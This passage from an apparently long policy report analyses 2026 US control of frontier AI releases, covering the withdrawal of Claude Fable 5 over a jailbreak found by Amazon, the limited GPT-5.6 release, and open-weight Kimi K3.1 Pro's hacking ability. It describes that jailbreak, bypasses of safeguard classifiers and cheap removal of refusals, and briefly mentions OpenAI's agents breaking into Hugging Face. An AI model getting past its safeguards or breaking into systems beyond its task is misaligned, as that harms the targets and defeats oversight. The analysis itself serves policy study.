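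Defenders of the state laws answer that there is not yet a federal rule to give way to. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. Their laws may also make a federal one easier to write. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the substance of the three state laws into federal law and then stop the states from adding to it, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as "reverse federalism." Companies would then have one set of rules, but California could no longer correct its definition of an incident on its own.

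## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the delay of GPT-5.6

While Congress discussed a federal rule, the White House began to control the release of frontier models without one. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch, then persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of one of its own. President Trump had just signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

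### The order of 2 June

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, officials disagreed about how strictly to control such models. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump said he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

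Reports conflict on what the abandoned draft contained. *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* (The Next Web) says it proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls it "nearly identical" to the order Trump eventually signed. The two articles may describe different versions of the draft.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It told several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would receive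 it early. The order places the 30 days before release to these partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public could wait longer.

The order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic had largely left out organisations like these when it chose partners for Mythos Preview.

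Under the order's final clause on frontier models, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials therefore could not derive a licensing power from the order, but they kept their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### How Fable 5 left the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to Project Glasswing partners.

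By then the company and the administration already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose" and Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

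Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards and made it give information about software flaws. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

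At 1 p.m. the next day, by Anthropic's account, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed shortly after 5 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, as quoted in a Bloomberg report reprinted by NewsTimes (2026). The licence requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, even those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

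### The government's account

Sacks said publicly that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports this account, in which the administration acted reluctantly, alongside Anthropic's. Other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of discussion, and one told Axios that "our hands were tied" (*They screwed us*, 2026).

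Anthropic said it had told the government about the launch in advance and received approval. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. The accounts conflict on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem, and no public record settles this. They don't necessarily conflict on timing, because officials may well have spent hours on the telephone and still given Anthropic only 90 minutes to act.

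Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest official explanation in July. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said such work belonged to CAISI, another part of the department. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to.

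Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order. The order describes compliance as voluntary, but a company that heard this testimony would have good reason to treat it as compulsory.

### Whether the jailbreak justified the directive

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow. It mostly consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, whereas a universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The flaws the model found were minor and already known.

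The company also said that other models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports its later, fuller tests of this claim. In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic warned that requiring every developer to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". No developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 skilled people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a minor way around a new model's safeguards in its first week. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A rule against releasing any model with such a bypass would therefore be close to a ban on releasing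 models. Officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which is even stricter than Kevin Hassett's idea that models should be "proven safe".

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted to make its product available again. But its claims are specific enough for others to check. Anthropic also gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

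Fable's abilities gave the government a better argument than the jailbreak itself. An official told Axios that other models did not surpass the level of ability that Mythos had set. If Fable's safeguards failed completely, an attacker would gain abilities that GPT-5.5 could not provide, so even a small failure deserved more attention in Fable than in other models.

Anthropic replies that it had planned for small failures. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. The company set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It says Amazon's jailbreak fell within this safety margin. On 12 June, however, officials could not be sure how much further the same method might go. That uncertainty was a reason to investigate quickly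 and perhaps to pause access for a few days. It was less of a reason to keep the model from the public for almost three weeks, particularly if weaker models could produce the same results.

### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

The letter relied on export law, which Congress wrote mainly to control goods and technical knowledge leaving the country. The department can use a confidential "is informed" letter to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

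Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that these rules cover a person who only sends questions to a model. The user never receives the model's weights or source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence in a limited group of countries, but the letter's restrictions applied to foreigners from every country.

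The department could answer that foreign developers can obtain some of the technology through distillation, which means training their own models on Fable's replies. The essay finds this unconvincing. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is unclear why the possibility of distillation should make providing access to a model one.

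A legal technology company sued over the directive on 23 June. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had already objected in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the controls and who would make that decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). If Congress had written a law for this purpose, a developer could usually find the answers to the last two questions in it.

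### How the models returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and on 26 June the government let the company provide Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work than before. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear why the government required an improvement on the old ones, and the administration has not published an evaluation that might explain it.

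Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his formal reason for lifting the controls, which was an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The phrase refers to the risk that a controlled product reaches the wrong people. Other developers cannot tell from it how much risk the department will accept.

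Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and safeguards, computing power for their tests, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first of these if Anthropic's tests were right.

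### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before Fable had returned, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Fable had already reached the public when officials acted, so GPT-5.6 is the clearer example of control before release.

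OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making such arrangements the "long-term default" because they kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. It said it was cooperating because this seemed the surest way to release the model more widely within weeks.

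CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given the release a "green light", but a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

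That accurately describes the June order, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement a week earlier that the government had approved Fable. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It probably did not agree only out of fear of the same treatment, since it had reportedly been working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

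### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, but the White House did not publish it. The order had classified the hacking tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. When asked about this, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

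The public knows about the framework mainly from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that it covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It excluded open-weight models. During the review, developers would have to keep a model in a secure environment, limit their own employees' access and log who used it. Several officials would take part, with no single agency responsible. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to correct a problem.

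There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them, and a precise account of what a model can attack might help criminals. But these reasons do not explain why the public cannot know who makes a decision, how long it may take or whether a company can challenge it.

On 9 September, groups that rarely agree on regulation asked Trump to publish the framework. They included the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework, but warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and put smaller laboratories at a disadvantage.

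### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) Like the framework, the Accord is voluntary. The companies agreed to safety controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Accord leaves room for later legislation.

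The Accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced these, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
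| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for those controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits that description quite well, so the Accord may help with dangers that arise before anybody considers a release.

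The companies set their own minimum standards and hire their own auditors, and the auditors have no deadline. An auditor hired on 31 December could still be reading documents when the company releases its next model.

### What it cost customers and other companies

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. Politicians elsewhere in Europe took the shutdown as a warning about depending on American AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared that dependence to having electricity that somebody else could disconnect.

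In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of people using AI tools. An American business with foreign engineers might have had to exclude them from its own software, even if they worked in the same office as everyone else.

Rivals could keep selling their existing models while Fable was unavailable, though Anthropic could also still sell its older ones. OpenAI benefited less than it might have because the government delayed its newest model too. In August, smaller developers that had not attended the briefings faced having to decide whether to join a programme without having seen its terms, as Semafor pointed out.

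Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, but a competitor might. If officials act on private calls without publishing the evidence, customers cannot tell a sincere warning from an attempt to keep a better product off the market. Developers may also tell the government less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage them from being open about their models.

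### What critics and defenders concluded

The Cato Institute opposes licensing but concluded that the White House had created something worse. An agency like the FDA works within limits set by Congress. It must justify its decisions on technical grounds, and companies can challenge them. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private with officials who had published no standard. Cato thinks that a formal agency would still be open to political pressure and too slow for AI, but that outsiders could at least see and dispute its decisions.

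In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is more concerned about secret presidential power. It warns that the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, and the White House says the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with Fable, but under secret rules the public might never learn of such abuses. The Center accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

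Sexton, writing for Third Way, argues that Congress should require review before release, the opposite of Cato's conclusion. Sexton notes that the officials Amazon alerted had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations, and asks whether they would have treated GPT-5.5 the same way after a similar call. The later treatment of GPT-5.6 does not settle the question. OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order, but this may be because OpenAI agreed to the request and its model was not yet in public use.

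Officials who want the government to be able to act quickly at its own discretion think a formal process could leave the country exposed during legal disputes. The government can restore access to a model in a day, whereas a bank cannot undo the theft of its customers' data. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict controls, also wants the government to have the authority, whatever its present abilities, because he thinks companies should not regulate themselves. His argument supports public control in general, which a statute would provide at least as well as a private letter.

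### Whether published rules would have changed the outcome

If Congress had already given an agency the power to suspend a model, the agency's response to the same report from Amazon would have depended on its published standard. A standard based on how much a jailbreak added to the abilities of existing tools would have required the agency to try Amazon's method on other models. Anthropic's results suggest that the agency would have found little difference, and it could probably have learned this within days. A standard that forbade every jailbreak would have led to the same shutdown and required the withdrawal of most other frontier models. Publishing that standard would not have fixed it, but developers and legislators could have challenged it before anyone lost access.

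Written reasons would also have helped. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak and had to work out which report had prompted the directive. With the technical details, it could have started on the new classifier immediately or shown sooner that the finding was minor.

An appeal would have made less difference. No court could have reviewed the evidence in 90 minutes, and an ordinary lawsuit might have lasted longer than the shutdown. An automatic time limit seems more useful. For example, a suspension could lapse after a week unless the agency gave the company its evidence and published a summary. Sexton similarly wants decisions to be time-limited and reversible where possible.

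The agency could still act quickly under this approach. If criminals were using a universal jailbreak to attack power stations, it could suspend the model within an hour, explain its decision afterwards, and keep the jailbreak method secret until the developer had fixed the flaw. The security argument therefore supports letting the agency act without a prior hearing, but it does little to justify having no published standard.

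Some of the damage would remain even under a well-written law. Most defenders waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, even though its developer cooperated and the review was fairly quick. Officials may also err toward blocking too much, because people are more likely to blame the government for a cyberattack than for software they never received. Cato's concern about political pressure applies to any agency under the president, and Sexton admits that giving the executive branch authority over releases could invite interference like the Fable directive. An official could still invent a pretext under clear rules, although it would be easier to expose.

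Helen Toner, who leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks release is the wrong main checkpoint. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Toner argues that companies will push for any pre-launch test to finish quickly, so testers may rush it. Toner would instead assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company planned to release them. This would also cover theft and misuse inside the company. A quarterly review could still miss a model that a company trained and released between reviews, so it would need a rule for new models as well.

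The events of June are a stronger argument against control without published standards and reasons than against control before release. They also weaken the case for leaving things as they are, because developers were not free to decide even without a licensing law. Passing such a law would not necessarily solve this. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls, officials who disliked a decision under the new process could send another letter. The Center for American Progress therefore wants its safeguards to apply whichever legal power the government uses.

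## Open-weight models and foreign competition: the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In June 2026 the US government briefly barred foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5. By 4 November anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It attacks simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, according to the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Because Moonshot AI published the model's weights, nobody can withdraw it.

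Opponents of pre-release rules argue that a domestic rule may be futile if people can download a similar model from abroad, and that it may let China take the lead if it slows American developers while Chinese ones continue. The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro helps to test both objections.

### How Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability

Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro available in its apps and paid service on 23 October 2026, twelve days before it published the weights. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

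The extra training also made the model better at breaking into software, which nobody had set out to teach it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that the general training data contained security material and that some of the reinforcement learning exercises were security tasks. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

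To measure the effect, Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
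| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The unfiltered version scored 57 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Either most of the hacking ability came with general programming skill, or Moonshot's filter missed a lot of relevant material.

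Removing material from training is still harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In a report published on 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees put the cost of doing this to a comparable Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). To restore missing knowledge, an attacker would have to collect suitable material and train on it, though much of that material is public.

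Refusals would have made little difference to K3.1 Pro. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the model did not refuse any of the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Both objections depend on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between an open-weight model's release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

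Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and finds a longer gap. Gaps in hacking ability are longer still. In July the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched a closed model from February on short tasks, but only one from the previous November on long attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, examined GLM-5.2's successor.

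| Measured by | What the gap covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for the best open models from January 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

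The institute's December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this range. Kimi performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, which had stronger security measures than earlier ones, and neither model completed the hardest. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

All these figures count from the date a closed model became available outside its developer. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lead inside the laboratories is probably longer. The institute thinks the gap in hacking ability has stayed roughly the same since July. Even with a steady gap, the models anyone can download keep getting more dangerous.

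### The case for open weights

A company that publishes weights gives up control over price as well as use. Anyone with enough computers can offer the model, so customers can choose between suppliers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. The House chairmen are critical of Chinese models but accept that American firms adopt them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading models. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, used them for work such as customer assistance and coding.

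A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to the developer. The hospital also keeps the model if the developer goes bankrupt or a government orders a shutdown, whereas customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access in June. Some users have needs that no large company is likely to meet. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phones without a signal.

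Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, alter them and repeat one another's experiments. The AI Security Institute worries about misuse of these models but also lists safety research among their benefits.

The argument that open weights help defenders is more contested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Moonshot also expects open access to help people check old code that rarely gets a security review. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses developers' safety practices, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

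Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that an open model can help a defender in an emergency. But the company employs many AI engineers, so its success is weak evidence that a hospital with two IT staff would gain as much from an open model as its attackers would.

### How much danger one more model adds

Sayash Kapoor, who had argued against licensing, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to weigh these claims in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, which means the danger a model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and older tools. To estimate it, an assessor:

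1. describes a particular threat, such as theft from a bank's network
2. finds out how serious the threat already is without open models
3. considers how well existing defences deal with it
4. looks for evidence that open models make it worse
5. asks how easily people could defend against the added danger
6. states the assumptions and what remains uncertain

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, so those studies could not show how much danger open models added. The test doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues also found that open image models added considerable risk of fake intimate images of real people.

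How much Kimi K3.1 Pro added to what criminals could already do depends on the task. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open model scored higher, so K3.1 Pro added little to what a criminal could already download for that purpose. On the institute's simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro did add something here, because Anthropic restricts who may use Mythos 5 and can watch for abuse, so most criminals did not have it.

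Evidence of actual attacks is hard to interpret. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models against serious targets. Measuring the marginal risk would also require knowing whether the attacker could have broken in with older tools.

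The test misses cumulative risk when developers apply it one release at a time. If ten companies in turn publish models that are each 5% more useful to attackers than the last, each company can fairly say that its model adds little, but attackers end up about 63% better equipped (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Moonshot's own principle has this problem. Under it, the company's open models should stay behind closed ones that have been public for at least three months, but that limit rises whenever a closed developer releases something better. A regulator could instead compare each model with what was available on a fixed date, perhaps the last time banks and hospitals had strengthened their defences.

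### Why mistakes with open weights last

Moonshot could not withdraw K3.1 Pro if it had underestimated the model's marginal risk. People with copies of the model can also give it new tools or train it further. The AI Security Institute has called the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

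The danger from a published model can decline over time. The model becomes less useful to attackers once software companies have repaired the flaws it can find, and newer models will eventually make it obsolete. Most of the harm from a model that is good at hacking would probably come in the first months. The danger from a model that explained how to make a pathogen would last longer, because human vulnerability to disease can't be patched like a software flaw.

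This is a reason to assess open weights more strictly than a hosted service before release, including by testing them with the safeguards removed. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to consider harm from modified copies, but no American law could have made Moonshot delay publication in Beijing.

### Whether foreign downloads make domestic rules futile

A rule for American developers cannot stop a criminal from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. The objection is right to that extent, and a law meant to keep anyone from getting such abilities would fail.

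However, some of the dangers that rules address are unrelated to whether people can download a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, and a duty to contain agents during testing would be just as useful if every Chinese laboratory published its weights. The objection about foreign competition also applies only after a foreign model has caught up, which in hacking has recently taken about four to seven months.

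The AI Security Institute describes the gap as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed developer's protections. Mozilla's use of Claude Mythos Preview to repair Firefox is evidence that defenders can use such notice, since the repairs also protect users against attackers with Kimi. But some volunteer maintainers could not keep up with Anthropic's reports. A few months' notice helps organisations that can repair software quickly much more than it helps a small water company that installs updates once a year. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's warning that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time.

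The value of a few months for defending against biological weapons is speculative. Governments might use the time to improve checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA, but they could not develop and distribute vaccines against every pathogen a model might describe.

A country can also regulate foreign models within its borders, as the European AI Act does. The House chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product.

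There is some precedent for removing foreign technology, but the removal was late and expensive. American carriers kept buying network equipment from Huawei and ZTE after a 2012 warning from Congress, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. A model is harder to find than a radio on a mast, since a company can download it, alter it, rename it and build it into another product. The chairmen found that much of the current use was hard to track. Rules requiring removal could probably bind banks, cloud companies and government contractors, which have auditors and could lose their licences, but criminals would ignore them.

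The White House's voluntary framework excludes open-weight models, so a Chinese company can publish one without any American review, even if it is as capable as the closed models under review. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Whether release rules hand China the lead

If the government had made every American developer wait the 13 days that OpenAI waited with GPT-5.6 in June, while Chinese developers kept to their own schedule, the public lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro would have fallen from 64 days to 51. Later reviews need not shrink the lead further if companies keep working on their next models during each review, because each new model would still come out only 13 days late. A ten-week review would have eliminated the lead. The harm to competition therefore depends heavily on how long officials take, so an understaffed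 agency is a problem for the country as well as for companies.

A lead in the models developers use internally matters as well as a lead in the models they release. A developer can use a model internally while officials review it, so requiring approval before release need not slow research much. It would slow research more if the rule also restricted internal use, or if the company needed income from the release to pay for its next model. No country has yet required approval for frontier models long enough to test this.

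So far, American companies have used Chinese models for reasons other than regulation. The chairmen cite price, convenience and the lack of a competitive American open-weight model. They also note that Chinese developers are bearing heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. Repealing the disclosure laws in California and New York would change none of this. But opponents could fairly reply that strict liability for published weights would discourage the American alternatives the chairmen want, which was Yann LeCun's complaint about SB 1047. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

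Faster American releases might even help Chinese developers. The chairmen's report argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation from American models, often through fraudulent accounts. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, delaying public release could also delay the copies. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of Moonshot's progress came from Fable. A company could also protect its lead by checking its customers better, without delaying releases.

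### China's own rules and the prospect of an agreement

Chinese developers are subject to regulation, though the competition argument often assumes they are not. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for testing the model with at least 2,000 questions and checking that it refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden ones.

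Chinese developers have therefore advanced quickly under a form of pre-release review, which is some evidence that review and rapid progress are compatible. That evidence is limited because the standard deals mainly with political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and people's rights, so a model could pass it and still be very good at hacking. The measures also exempt services not offered to the public in mainland China, and they do not clearly cover publishing weights for foreigners to download.

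Moonshot's decision to remove cyberattack material suggests that Chinese developers may worry about misuse for reasons of their own. The chairmen also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, American criminals would have fewer new models to download, and American companies that had come to depend on them would struggle. Beijing has not announced such a policy, so these effects are speculative.

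An agreement between governments would answer both objections most directly, but it is also the most speculative reply. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither limits what a developer may train or publish. The two countries share an interest, since an attacker can use Kimi K3.1 Pro against a bank in Shanghai as easily as against one in Chicago. But they would need a way to check compliance. Inspectors could look for the huge data centres that frontier training requires, but a finished model fits on a few disks, and one leaked copy would defeat a ban on publishing it.

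## Who may block a release: two company proposals and three bills in Congress

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for a federal law, and the White House restricted models from both companies without such a law. Both companies think someone outside the developer should examine the most capable models, but they disagree about whether a bad result should be able to stop a release. By early December, three groups of legislators had written bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

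### OpenAI's proposal: a test without a veto

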